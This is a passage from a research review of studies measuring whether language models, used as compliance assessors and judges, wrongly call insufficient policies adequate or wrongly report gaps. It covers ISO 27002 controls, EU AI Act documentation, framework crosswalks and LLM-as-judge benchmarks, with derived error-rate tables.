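At Organisation A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy of 90.67 per cent means it gave 94 wrong verdicts. Only a few ways of dividing those errors among the three labels match its average recall across labels of 91.85 per cent, and in all of them the model wrongly found gaps in four to six of the 110 fully covered requirements. Its average precision and F1 then imply that it called about 42 insufficiently covered requirements "fully covered". The same calculation for Organisation B gives 20 false gaps and about 62 false "fully covered" verdicts.

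| Claude 3.5 Sonnet under PACE (estimates) | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| False-gap rate | 5% (5 of 110) | 15% (20 of 130) |
| False-adequate rate | 5% (42 of 897) | 7% (62 of 877) |
| Share of "fully covered" verdicts that were wrong | 29% | 36% |

By the two error rates, the model was no quicker to pass an insufficient policy than to fault an adequate one, and at Organisation B it was the stricter way round. But because so few requirements were adequate to begin with, someone who took the list of "fully covered" requirements and closed those files would close about a third of them wrongly. (The estimates leave out the milder overstatement of calling a requirement partly covered when the policy has nothing on it.)

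Expert reviewers rated the listed gaps higher than the suggested remedies. On a five-point scale, the gaps scored 4.3 for correctness at Organisation A and 4.1 at Organisation B, while the remedies scored 3.7 and 3.5 for usefulness. A model can often detect that a policy names no owner, but it can't work out from the text who the owner should be.

### Small models on ordinary computers

*ReCon* (Negi, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models small enough to run on a desktop computer without a graphics processor, which matters because many companies would rather not send their security policies to an outside provider. The models judged three real sets of policies against the 93 security controls in the international standard ISO 27002. For each control, a model saw the five most relevant passages, about 1,000 words in total, and answered "conformity" or "non-conformity".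 Certified auditors supplied the policies and their own verdicts, which served as the reference.

The auditors found that 169 of the 279 controls conformed: 21 in the first set, all 93 in the second and 55 in the third. A program that always answered "conformity" would therefore agree with the auditors 61 per cent of the time. Mistral 7B agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, only about five percentage points more.

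Negi and colleagues therefore also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of conforming cases the model gets right and the share of non-conforming cases it gets right. A model that always answers "conformity" would score 50 per cent on this measure. The eight models scored between 52.4 and 75.0 per cent.

Balanced accuracy still hides the direction of the errors, since it depends only on the sum of the two error rates. But Negi and colleagues print two more statistics. One is Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The other is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the correlation between the model's verdicts and the auditors'. Both depend on how often the model answers "conformity", and that is the missing piece. Let p be the share of cases that truly conform (0.606), q the share that the model calls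 conforming, and J twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Then

MCC² = J² × p(1 − p) / (q(1 − q))

false-adequate rate = q − pJ

false-gap rate = 1 − q − (1 − p)J

The top equation has two solutions for q, but only one matches the reported kappa. For Granite 4.1 8B, J is 0.5 and MCC is 0.548, so q is either 0.73 or 0.27. Only 0.73 gives the reported kappa of 0.528. This calculation assumes that Negi and colleagues pooled the three policy sets, and the kappas of all eight models fit that assumption to within rounding.

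| Model | Balanced accuracy | False-adequate rate (estimate) | False-gap rate (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.6% | 90% | 1% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 68.0% | 61% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4% | 58% | 13% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 75.0% | 42% | 8% |
| Granite 4.1 3B | 73.4% | 27% | 26% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 4% | 87% |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 52.4% | 4% | 91% |
| Phi-4 14B | 59.9% | 1% | 80% |

Four of the eight models lean heavily toward "adequate", three lean at least as heavily the other way, and one leans neither way. Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B have almost the same balanced accuracy, but Mistral judged nine in ten insufficient controls to be adequate, while Gemma judged nearly nine in ten adequate controls to be insufficient. These results do not show that small models as a group err in one direction.

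The ranking by balanced accuracy can also mislead a buyer. Granite 4.1 8B ranks first but passed 42 per cent of the insufficient controls. A smaller Granite model scored less than two points lower and passed 27 per cent. A company that fears hidden gaps more than wasted effort should prefer the smaller model. The evidence is narrow, though, because all 110 insufficient controls come from two organisations. The auditor of the remaining set found nothing wrong with it.

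That clean result and the 61 per cent overall are much higher than the 11 to 13 per cent that Saha and Shukla's researchers found fully covered. The organisations and standards differ, so these policies may have been better. But the auditors had no "partly" option and had to round each borderline case up or down, and they may have rounded up more often than Saha and Shukla's rubric would allow. If so, some of the false gaps in the table are cases where the model applied a stricter rule than the auditor.

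### Mistaking the requirement for the policy

Negi and colleagues examined the models' errors on two controls, one that the policy met and one that it didn't. The unmet control was about data masking, or hiding part of a sensitive value, such as all but the last four digits of a card number. Gemma 3n answered that the policy mentioned data masking, but the policy contained nothing about it. The phrase came from the requirement, which was in the same prompt.

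Many of the models made this mistake. It is worse than treating relevant evidence as sufficient, because here there was no relevant evidence. A prompt can easily cause it by accident. If the prompt gives the requirement and then the policy passages, it contains everything the requirement asks for, and a weak model may lose track of which text came from the policy. Negi and colleagues partly blame their own prompt for this reason. A reviewer can catch the error by asking the model to quote its evidence and searching the policy for the quoted words.

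The wording of the prompt had other effects. Under a loose prompt, Llama 3.2 3B repeated the question. Under a stricter one, it structured its answer properly but left out the evidence the prompt asked for. The stricter prompt also told models to answer "non-conformity" when uncertain, so weak models could default to that answer without assessing the policy. If the main runs used the same instruction, it may explain why both Gemma models and Phi-4 faulted nearly everything. A low false-adequate rate produced by this default wouldn't show that a model had based its answers on the policy.

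Negi and colleagues also asked for a confidence score, which varied with the verdict. "Non-conformity" answers came with a score of 30, and "conformity" answers with 90 or 95. Gemma 3 4B gave 65 both when it was right and when it was wrong. A filter that accepts high-confidence answers and sends the rest to a human would here accept every "conformity" answer, including the false ones, and leave the human to review the reported gaps.

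### Newer models that almost never say "covered"

In a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Automated Regulatory Gap Analysis*, Mariyanayagam (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent models in this group of studies. An expert at a compliance software company supplied 93 security risks. A third came with no countermeasure, a third with a partial one, and a third with a full countermeasure and a formal control. For each risk, the model had to pick the matching ISO 27002 clause and then judge whether the organisation's measures covered it. Each model did this once from memory and once with a search that supplied the text of likely clauses.

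| Model and set-up | Right ISO clause | Right coverage verdict | Times it answered "covered" (31 would be right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 43.0% | 59.1% | 6 |
| GPT-5.1, with search | 79.6% | 65.6% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 86.0% | 62.4% | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with search | 84.9% | 62.4% | 1 |

Even if every "covered" answer was correct, the false-gap rate was at least 74 per cent (23 of 31) in all four set-ups. It was 100 per cent for GPT-5.1 with search, which never answered "covered" and so can't have called an insufficient measure "covered".

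The thesis's abstract gives a much higher figure for the same set-up, 98.9 per cent. This is a "relaxed" accuracy, which accepts "partially covered" as correct when the right answer is "covered". Mariyanayagam adopted it because the line between the two is subjective, which is a reasonable concern. But it gives full marks to a model that recognised none of the 31 complete cases, so it can't show whether a model can tell sufficient evidence from nearly sufficient evidence.

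The models were probably this strict because they and the expert applied different standards for full coverage. The expert treated a short countermeasure and control statement as complete. The prompt told the models to answer "covered" only if the countermeasure and control statement fully satisfy the clause, and a few lines from a risk register rarely address every element of an ISO clause. When search gave the models the clause's full text, GPT-5.1's "covered" answers fell from six to none and Claude's from eight to one, which fits this explanation. If so, the models correctly applied a stricter rule than the reference did. Picking the wrong clause would also make a good countermeasure look inadequate. This may account for some of GPT-5.1's errors from memory, but it can't account for most of Claude's, since Claude usually picked the right clause.

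Mariyanayagam considers the strictness the safer error, and it often is, but staff who receive the recommendations can't tell which of the 31 complete cases need no changes.

The thesis also found that the models did better when they could search for the requirement than when they relied on memory. Besides the ISO clause, each model had to name the matching clause in guidance that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, published in June 2025. From memory, neither model named any of these clauses correctly. With search, they got about a third right, although the right clause was among the five candidates the search returned 63 per cent of the time. The models' median confidence in their chosen clause was still 9 out of 10 in every set-up, including the one where GPT-5.1 picked the wrong ISO clause more than half the time. A coverage verdict against the wrong clause looks the same as a sound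 one but is worthless, however careful the reading.

A specialised system does somewhat better than a general model, at least in the field it was built for. In *ComplianceNLP*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested a system they built for financial regulation on 423 pairs of an obligation and a policy from one institution. Of these, 210 were compliant, 128 had a partial gap and 85 had a full gap. The system's F1 was 87.7 per cent, against 84.2 for GPT-4o with a similar search. The largest gain came from a map of cross-references between provisions. The system's precision and recall imply that about 17 of the 215 pairs it called compliant had a gap (a false-adequate rate of 8 per cent) and that it faulted about 12 compliant pairs (a false-gap rate of 6 per cent).

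The system usually missed full gaps because the regulation implied an obligation without stating it, the requirement depended on a chain of three or more cross-references, or a rule was specific to one country. In each case the system missed part of the requirement, so the policy seemed to satisfy it better than it did. Guo and colleagues also report that a more sensitive setting, meant for daily use, catches 91 per cent of full gaps instead of 80. These figures may be unreliable, because the precision and recall for the three labels imply about 480 verdicts on 423 pairs, which is impossible if each pair gets one verdict.

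### Mappings from one framework to another

Most large companies must meet more than one standard. A company that has already documented its compliance with NIST's catalogue will want to reuse that work for ISO 27002 or the card-payment standard. To do so, it needs a crosswalk, which maps the entries of one framework to those of another. Language models can draft a complete crosswalk in minutes. The risk of overstatement is different here because the model never sees the company's policy. The model judges how two requirements relate, and the company then decides whether its controls cover the new requirement.

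Most crosswalks record only that two entries are related. In *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines*, Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) point out that this doesn't show whether the entries are equivalent, whether they merely overlap, or whether one is a prerequisite for the other. Their guidance for NIST describes several more informative kinds of mapping, one of which borrows its labels from set theory. If each requirement is a set of demands, two requirements, A and B, can relate in five ways. The right-hand columns show what each relation lets a company conclude.

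| Relation of A to B | A company that meets A | A company that meets B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | also meets B | also meets A |
| Subset (B demands all that A does, and more) | meets part of B | also meets A |
| Superset (A demands all that B does, and more) | also meets B | meets part of A |
| Intersects (each demands something the other doesn't) | meets part of B | meets part of A |
| No relationship | has shown nothing about B | has shown nothing about A |

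Suppose a company's internal standard requires a review of all user accounts once a year. Clause 7.2.4 of the card-payment standard requires, among other things, a review every six months and an acknowledgement from management, so the internal rule is a subset of it. If a model labels the two "equal" and the company uses its evidence for the internal rule to show that it meets the clause, it will overstate its compliance, recording the clause as met with only half the reviews done and no acknowledgement from management. The same wrong label does no harm if the company uses evidence for the clause to show that it meets the internal rule, because anyone who meets the stricter clause also meets the looser rule.

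Labeling an overlap "equal" is worse, because it overstates coverage in both directions. NIST's account management control, AC-2, and clause 7.2.4 of the card-payment standard both require account reviews. But AC-2 also covers creating and disabling accounts, while clause 7.2.4 sets a review frequency that AC-2 leaves blank, so evidence of meeting one isn't enough to show that the other is met. A crosswalk error also spreads further than a wrong verdict on one policy, because it affects every company that uses the crosswalk.

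The right label for the relation between two requirements can depend on whether mappers compare their wording, their meaning, or the results of carrying them out, so Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to state which they compared. For example, two standards might both contain the sentence "Review accounts at the defined frequency", but the results will differ if one organisation sets the frequency at a month and another at two years. Even a properly labelled relation is still somebody's judgement. NIST's glossary entry *Relationship* defines the term as a comparison that the developer of the mapping "asserts".

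*Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Voicu, 2026), written for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the most informative test of how well models map policies to controls, though the test is small. An unnamed language model sorted 20 controls from the Alliance's catalogue for AI systems into the categories of FAIR-CAM, a framework that groups controls by what they do. Some prevent, detect or respond to losses, some keep other controls working, and some support decisions. A policy on the security of model training, for instance, belongs in the decision-support category because it sets expectations and doesn't itself stop an attack.

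The model's agreement with a human expert was very high by the usual measure (a kappa of 0.85), and it never invented a category. Voicu then tested it on eight minimal pairs of control descriptions. The two descriptions in each pair shared most of their words, but one control assessed a threat and the other resisted it, which should have changed the answer. The model distinguished them in three of the eight pairs.

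The two results are compatible because most controls in an ordinary sample are easy to place. A model can agree with an expert on nearly all of them by matching vocabulary, and only the minimal pairs reveal that it is doing so. The mistake also affects coverage, because a crosswalk that lists a yearly threat assessment under controls that resist attacks makes a report look like a defence. With only eight pairs, however, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 76 per cent.

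Voicu's other checks gave mixed results. The model chose the same category 79 per cent of the time when a control was reworded without changing its meaning. For 11 of the controls, she could independently derive a category from published crosswalks, and the model agreed with it on seven. She attributes the four disagreements to ambiguity in the crosswalks. She may be right, in which case published crosswalks would be less reliable as an answer key.

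*AspisAI* (Tsafac Nkombong, Dag and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system in which a language model suggests links between standards, but a link is accepted only if both entries exist and it is consistent with references that NIST has published. This should stop invented links. It offers less protection against links wrongly labelled "equal", because Scarfone and colleagues class NIST's references for its Cybersecurity Framework as plain crosswalks, which record only that two entries are related. Tsafac Nkombong and colleagues compared seven of their own mappings with NIST's references. Four matched exactly, and the other three pointed to a different control in the same family, which they did not count as errors. That is reasonable for finding the right part of a standard, but not for deciding whether evidence for one control satisfies another, because a neighbouring control may require something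 entirely different.

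## Do models lean toward finding coverage adequate?

Some language models overstate compliance by a wide margin, others are slightly too strict, and several switch between the two when the task changes. The studies of security policies suggested this, but they rarely reported whether the errors were too lenient or too strict. A study of the EU's AI Act reported this for ten models.

### Ten models and the AI Act

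The Act places its heaviest demands on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A company that sells such a system has to assess whether it complies, and technical documentation is usually the main evidence. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models judge this documentation. Companies keep the real documents confidential, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 120 excerpts about fictional systems. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles of the Act, on risk management, data governance, record-keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and cybersecurity. For two thirds of the excerpts, the researchers steered GPT-4.1 mini toward a specific violation, which had to be "subtle and not blatant".

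Three legal experts from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers read each excerpt. They scored the probability that the system complied from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high), and the median of their scores is the reference verdict. The models got the same excerpt, the text of the article and nearly the same instructions. Signed error is the model's score minus the experts' median, averaged over all 120 excerpts, so a positive figure means the model was too favourable on average.

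| Model | Signed error | Scored above the experts | Scored below the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |
| Grok 3 mini | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Gemma 3 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| Grok 4 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-5 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
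| o3 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |

Five models lean toward scoring coverage too high and five toward scoring it too low, but the upward leans are about three times as large on average (0.44 points against 0.15). The most extreme model, o3 mini, scored 65 excerpts too high and two too low. These counts understate its leniency, because the maximum score is 5 and a model cannot overscore an excerpt that the experts gave a 5. Of the experts' individual scores, 31 per cent were 5. If a similar share of their median scores were 5, o3 mini overscored nearly four in five of the excerpts that it could have overscored.

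Marino and colleagues also convert the scores into yes-or-no verdicts, counting 4 and 5 as compliant. The F1 for o3 mini was 0.736. Since it almost never scored below the experts, nearly all of its errors must be cases where it passed an insufficient excerpt. It probably passed about half of the insufficient excerpts, assuming again that the medians were distributed like the individual scores.

Some of the downward leans could easily be chance. GPT-5 scored 20 excerpts too high and 31 too low, and a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in six if errors in either direction were equally likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro's split of 12 to 36 is very unlikely to be chance. But the experts often disagreed with each other, so a different panel could have changed the reference scores by more than some of these leans.

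A model's strength doesn't reliably predict whether it is lenient or strict. Four of the five models that lean up were small or already old when Marino and colleagues tested them, but the fifth, Grok 4, was neither, and the inexpensive Gemini 2.5 Flash leans down. The developer doesn't explain the direction either, since o3 mini and o3 both come from OpenAI but lean opposite ways. Legal training didn't help. Saul-54B, an open model specialised in law, had a signed error of +0.792, higher than any of the ten models.

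### Judges that miss violations

Researchers often use a language model as a judge to check another model's output against a set of rules. This task resembles compliance assessment, and in several recent tests most judges were too lenient.

*UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) compared four chatbots' answers to 1,124 questions with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One question was whether the state may accept a death-row prisoner who volunteers for medical experiments. Two of the researchers labelled each answer as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned. The misaligned answers tended to use reasonable-sounding arguments about efficiency or consent to reach conclusions the Declaration forbids. They rarely rejected a right openly, so a judge could easily miss the problem.

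Four models then judged the clear cases as either "aligned" or "misaligned". The table gives their error rates when the prompt named some of the Declaration's principles. The last column covers 711 answers that the researchers had labelled partially aligned, which the models judged separately.

| Judge | False-adequate rate | False-gap rate | Partially aligned, called "aligned" |
|---|---|---|---|
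| GPT-4o mini | 10% | 11% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18% | 9% | 45% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 21% | 7% | 53% |
| Fanar | 74% | 1% | 91% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, approved nearly everything it judged, but its safety filter blocked about a third of the cases, so its figures come from a smaller sample. GPT-4o mini raised false alarms and missed violations at almost equal rates. Raad and colleagues single it out as the strict exception because it raised 252 false alarms and missed only 112 violations, but aligned answers outnumbered misaligned ones by two to one, which gave it twice as many chances to raise a false alarm.

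That balance also depends on leaving out the partially aligned answers. If they count as insufficient, as partly covered requirements do in this report, GPT-4o mini's false-adequate rate rises to about 21 per cent, and all four judges lean toward leniency. This scoring is harsh on the judges, which had no middle label and so had to round each mixed answer up or down. A company that asks a model to answer only "compliant" or "non-compliant" forces the same choice.

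*COMPLIBENCH* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on a company's own rules. It used 318 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline, a healthcare provider and an insurer. In some turns, the service agent followed an altered guideline and so broke the real one. The judge read the guidelines and the conversation, and for each of the agent's turns it had to name the guideline that applied and decide whether the agent had violated it. The ranges below span the three industries.

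| Judge | Violations missed | Errors on compliant turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5–9% | 8–12% |
| GLM-5 | 8–14% | 14–21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10–18% | 13–22% |
| GPT-5 | 16–22% | 7–8% |
| GPT-4o | 43–49% | 10–17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 73–85% | 43–49% |

The right-hand column overstates the false-gap rate because it also counts turns where the judge correctly found no violation but named the wrong guideline. Yang and colleagues reviewed 208 of GPT-5's errors on compliant turns, and in 119 of them the main fault was naming the wrong guideline. GPT-5 and GPT-4o therefore missed violations far more often than they reported false ones, while for the top three models the two rates may be close.

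The test exaggerates leniency, though. When Yang and colleagues created violations, they searched for ones that a language model judge failed to detect, but they didn't select the compliant turns for difficulty in the same way. An unbiased judge would therefore probably miss more violations than it falsely reported.

Yang and colleagues conclude from their review that GPT-5 is too strict on compliant turns and too lenient on violations. The verdicts alone could hardly show anything else, because any wrong verdict on a compliant turn is too strict and any wrong verdict on a violation is too lenient. The individual mistakes are more informative. On compliant turns, GPT-5 sometimes insisted on exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. On violations, it accepted behaviour that resembled what the guideline required, such as continuing a conversation when the agent should have transferred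 the customer to a human.

Two more tests from 2026, in fields further from compliance, also found that most judges were lenient. In *OSReward* (2026), judges decided whether an AI agent had completed a task on a computer. They wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, and for the strongest judges the ratio was about two to one. GPT-5.2 and a Claude Haiku model were among the few strict judges. These ratios compare counts, so they depend partly on how many failed runs the test contained. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), every judge except GPT-5.4 gave higher scores than human experts did, out of five judges tested. Grok 4.3's average was only two percentage points above the experts' because its overly high and overly low scores mostly cancelled out. Its scores differed from theirs by 13 points on average, the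 most of the five.

Models also seem to trust what a company says about itself. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) wrote 18 mostly positive answers to a security questionnaire, as if from a business partner. The questions followed the CIS Controls, a widely used list of security safeguards. Fifty professionals and five models rated the risk behind each answer from 0 to 10. The professionals' ratings averaged 3.60, and the models' averaged 1.94.

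In one answer, the partner reported that its software inventory covered about 85 per cent of its software and that staff updated it by hand. The models gave this an average risk of 4.3, not far below the professionals' 5.5. In another, the partner reported a secure configuration process for all systems, with quarterly reviews, and admitted no weakness. The models gave this an average risk of 1.3, compared with the professionals' 3.7. The models' scores apparently reflect weaknesses that the partner discloses, but give its assurances more weight than the professionals' scores do.

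It is less certain that the models are wrong. The partner is fictional, so nobody can check its true risk, and the professionals disagreed widely. Only 21 of the 50 gave information security as their field. Still, the senior and specialist participants rated the risk higher than the rest, so inexperience doesn't explain the gap.

### Assessors that report too many gaps

Other assessors err the other way, some of them on tasks closer to a company's daily compliance checks. In *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, Voboril (2026) built a checker for the Austrian bank Erste Bank using Claude Opus 4.8. The model extracted 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and compared 11 real corporate loan applications with each rule. It marked 290 of the 396 checks "compliant". It marked most of the rest as violations, missing information, or policy exceptions, which the bank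 may allow but has to document.

Voboril reports that the checker flags too much rather than too little. The checker also correctly found policy exceptions that nobody at the bank had marked, such as missing collateral. But an expert examined only selected findings, so there is no count of false alarms to support the claim that it flags too much. There is even less evidence on whether it overstates compliance, because a proper test would require rechecking the 290 "compliant" verdicts.

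The checker marked 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew of in these applications, which is the one firm measure. In one of the two misses, the model identified the exception but answered "compliant" because the application already disclosed it. In the other, it could not determine whether some loan conditions belonged to the new loan or an old one, and did not flag that the new loan had none. Both errors were too lenient, although the developer describes the system as conservative.

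*TrustBench* (Gurnaney, 2026) gave six models simulated audits under SOC 2, an American standard for the security of service companies. For each audit, the models had to write a report based on up to eight documents, such as policies, access logs and lists of departed employees, in which Gurnaney had planted gaps. Low recall means a model missed many of the planted gaps, and low precision means many of its findings matched no planted gap.

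| Model | Recall | Precision | Findings per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94% | 47% | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 63% | 7.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 39% | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 50% | 8.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 48% | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 55% | 38% | 7.2 |

All six models reported many gaps that Gurnaney hadn't planted. GPT-4o did so while missing nearly half of the real ones, so a model can list many gaps and still overstate coverage. A reader might well assume from the number of findings that its assessment was thorough.

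The precision figures probably make the models look worse than they are. The scoring program searched each report for keywords and counted a valid finding as false if Gurnaney hadn't planted it. For example, it penalised Claude Opus 4.7 for reporting that staff had approved an emergency change in a private chat message, which left no audit trail. The benchmark also has only one author, 20 audits and a single run per model. Because every audit contained gaps, it doesn't measure how often a model would correctly report that a company has none.

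Models were too strict in several neighbouring fields as well:

- **Security flaws in code.** In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), general-purpose models wrongly flagged between 15 and 46 per cent of safe code samples as vulnerable. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 65 per cent of all samples, though the published scores imply that only about half had a flaw.
- **Code and its specification.** *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports "systematic overcorrection" when models judge whether code meets its stated requirements.
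- **Legal answers.** In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a judge compared answers about statutes with an official answer. It rejected 15 per cent of the answers that human raters accepted, often because they left out detail, and accepted only 3 per cent of those they rejected.

At least one model had no overall lean. In *BenGER* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini graded solutions to German legal problems, and its average score was within 0.01 points of the human reviewers'.

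### Do models tend to say yes?

People who answer surveys tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, which is called acquiescence bias. A model with the same bias would answer "yes" too often when asked "Is this control adequate?" Marino and colleagues worded their prompts to guard against this.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models of the GPT-4o generation for this bias, using legal texts. He asked each question in several ways. A neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void", and the others asked about the first option alone. The table shows GPT-4o's answers to the 3,394 questions in English.

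| Wording | Chose the first option | Chose the second option |
|---|---|---|
| Is it valid or void? | 2,129 | 1,265 |
| Is it valid? | 1,249 ("yes") | 2,145 ("no") |
| Do you agree that it is valid? | 1,417 ("yes") | 1,977 ("no") |
| Do you disagree that it is valid? | 1,476 ("no") | 1,918 ("yes") |

GPT-4o chose "valid" far fewer times in the second and third rows than in the top row, the opposite of what a habit of agreeing would produce. The same was true of the other four models. For these models, at least, a plain yes-or-no question in English seems to make a favourable verdict less likely.

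Braun concludes that the models are biased toward the word "no", whatever it means. His evidence is that even in the bottom row, where "no" means "valid", GPT-4o answered "no" more often (1,476 times) than it had chosen "void" under the neutral wording (1,265). The right comparison is with the 2,129 "no" answers that consistency would have produced in that row, so "no" was rarer than it should have been. The counts fit a simpler description, in which the models choose "valid" less often whenever the question mentions only that option. Part of the drop may also come from the order of the options, since the neutral wording always listed them in the same order and models may favour whichever comes first.

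The pattern doesn't hold in other languages. In German, GPT-4o chose the first option 132 times under the neutral wording and 283 times when asked about that option alone, while Llama 3.1 8B's count fell from 444 to 34. A company that writes its policies in German can't assume that a yes-or-no question will make the verdicts stricter.

### What decides the direction

The choice of model matters. Given the same prompt and excerpts, o3 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro ended up almost a full point apart on the AI Act. In Raad and colleagues' test, the four judges kept the same order from strictest to most lenient on the partially aligned answers when the prompt included worked examples.

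But the same model can lean differently on different tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strictest of the ten models on the AI Act, but it rated the partner's security risk at less than half the professionals' figure. GPT-4o mini showed little lean either way on human rights, but missed at least 73 per cent of the violations in the customer-service conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in 2026, found 92 per cent of the planted audit gaps and reported others that hadn't been planted, but it overstated about two in five of the neutral cases in Wang and colleagues' contract test. Of the models that appear in several of these studies, GPT-4o comes closest to a consistent lean. It overscored AI Act compliance and missed nearly half of the customer-service violations and nearly half of the audit gaps.

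Changing the wording of a task can reverse the direction of the same model's errors on the same cases. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models can apply rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. All seven errors were wrongful refusals, in which the model overlooked an exemption. When the researchers changed the prompt to make the model consider each exemption separately, wrongful refusals fell to four, but wrongful approvals rose from zero to 20.

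Simpson and colleagues work for a company whose rule-checking software competes with the models, so they have an interest in showing that the models are unreliable. But they also report that most of the original errors had disappeared by April, although the model's name hadn't changed, so a lean measured in one month may not be there in the next.

Their result also suggests why a model's oversights can make it either too strict or too lenient. A model that overlooks something gives the default answer, the one that stands if it finds nothing. An applicant who fails the main test is ineligible unless an exemption applies, so a model that overlooks the exemption wrongly rejects the applicant. When the task is to judge whether a service agent complied, the default is "compliant", and a judge that misses a violation wrongly passes the agent. This also fits Mariyanayagam's thesis, in which the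 models were to answer "covered" only if the measures fully satisfied the clause, and they almost never gave that answer.

In a policy review, the default finding depends on how the requester words the question. Asking "Does this policy violate the standard?" makes compliance the default, so a careless reading favours the company. A careless reading produces false gaps if the question is "Where does this policy meet each element of the standard?", because each element then counts as unmet until the reader finds text that meets it.

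Two results don't fit this account. Code is considered safe unless someone finds a flaw, but the models reported flaws that weren't there. Similarly, a contract doesn't contain a term unless someone can point to it, yet all ten models that Baratov and colleagues tested reported nonexistent terms more often than they missed real ones. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* suggests that models over-report flaws because security training data contains mostly vulnerable code. Models may likewise report the usual terms in a confidentiality agreement because such agreements normally contain them. If so, the direction of the error depends partly on what is typical of that type of document in the training data, and a well-written compliance policy probably resembles one that complies.

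The mix of cases can also create or hide a lean. If Raad and colleagues had used equal numbers of aligned and misaligned answers, GPT-4o mini would not have looked strict. Most of the answers in Pinto and colleagues' study were reassuring, which left many chances for misplaced trust and few for misplaced suspicion. Gurnaney's audits all contained gaps, so suspicion was usually correct. Most real policies fall between these extremes. At the organisations that Saha and Shukla studied, more than two in five requirements were partly covered. A model that counted those as fully covered would overstate compliance on a large scale, even if it judged every clear case correctly.

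## Why might a model call insufficient evidence adequate?

The best-known reason to expect lenient verdicts from a language model is sycophancy, which means shifting an answer toward what the requester seems to want. But a model can also pass an insufficient control when nobody wants a particular result. It may accept evidence just because it is relevant, judge the control without applying the requirement, or assume that a document contains what such documents usually contain. A model that reports on its own work may also misstate what it did.

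### Relevant text taken for sufficient text

*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) takes a distinction from evidence law, where relevance is judged for each piece of evidence and sufficiency for the record as a whole. In its example, a record shows that someone ordered a camera part on 5 February. The order is relevant to how long delivery took, but the record doesn't support an answer of "five days" unless it also shows that the part arrived on 10 February.

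To judge evidence insufficient, a model has to notice what is missing, and models are much worse at that than at matching text on the page. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether models could identify text that researchers had removed from a document, with the original alongside for comparison. Models scored an F1 of 86 to 99.5 per cent at spotting insertions, and their scores dropped by an average of 56.9 per cent on omissions, according to the summary in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). One proposed cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other, since missing words give it nothing to relate to. Scores improved substantially when the researchers put a placeholder at each gap, which supports that idea. Models did worse when there were fewer omissions, which is a concern for compliance work, where a policy may lack only an owner or a review date.

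An assessor, like a model that judges doctors' notes, usually has no complete original to compare with. In one case from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, researchers removed a critical examination finding from a note in two ways. A judge that assessed the note as a whole passed the original and both edited versions. A fact-by-fact check identified the missing finding in the version that omitted it completely.

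The closest test of whether models mistake relevant evidence for sufficient evidence comes from Chinese criminal law. *PROSE* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested two small models on whether the stated facts establish a given charge. Each case had four versions: the full facts, a shortened account that still supports the charge, an account without the decisive facts, and the bare accusation. Only the first two establish the charge. On 200 source cases, Qwen3-8B found the charge established in 63 per cent of the insufficient versions and GLM-4-9B in 84 per cent. The models wrongly rejected only 3 and 0.3 per cent of the sufficient versions, respectively.

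The models may have leaned toward "established" simply because published criminal judgments mostly record convictions. Generosity doesn't explain this error, which harms the person being judged. A tendency to please users is also an unlikely explanation, because these were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

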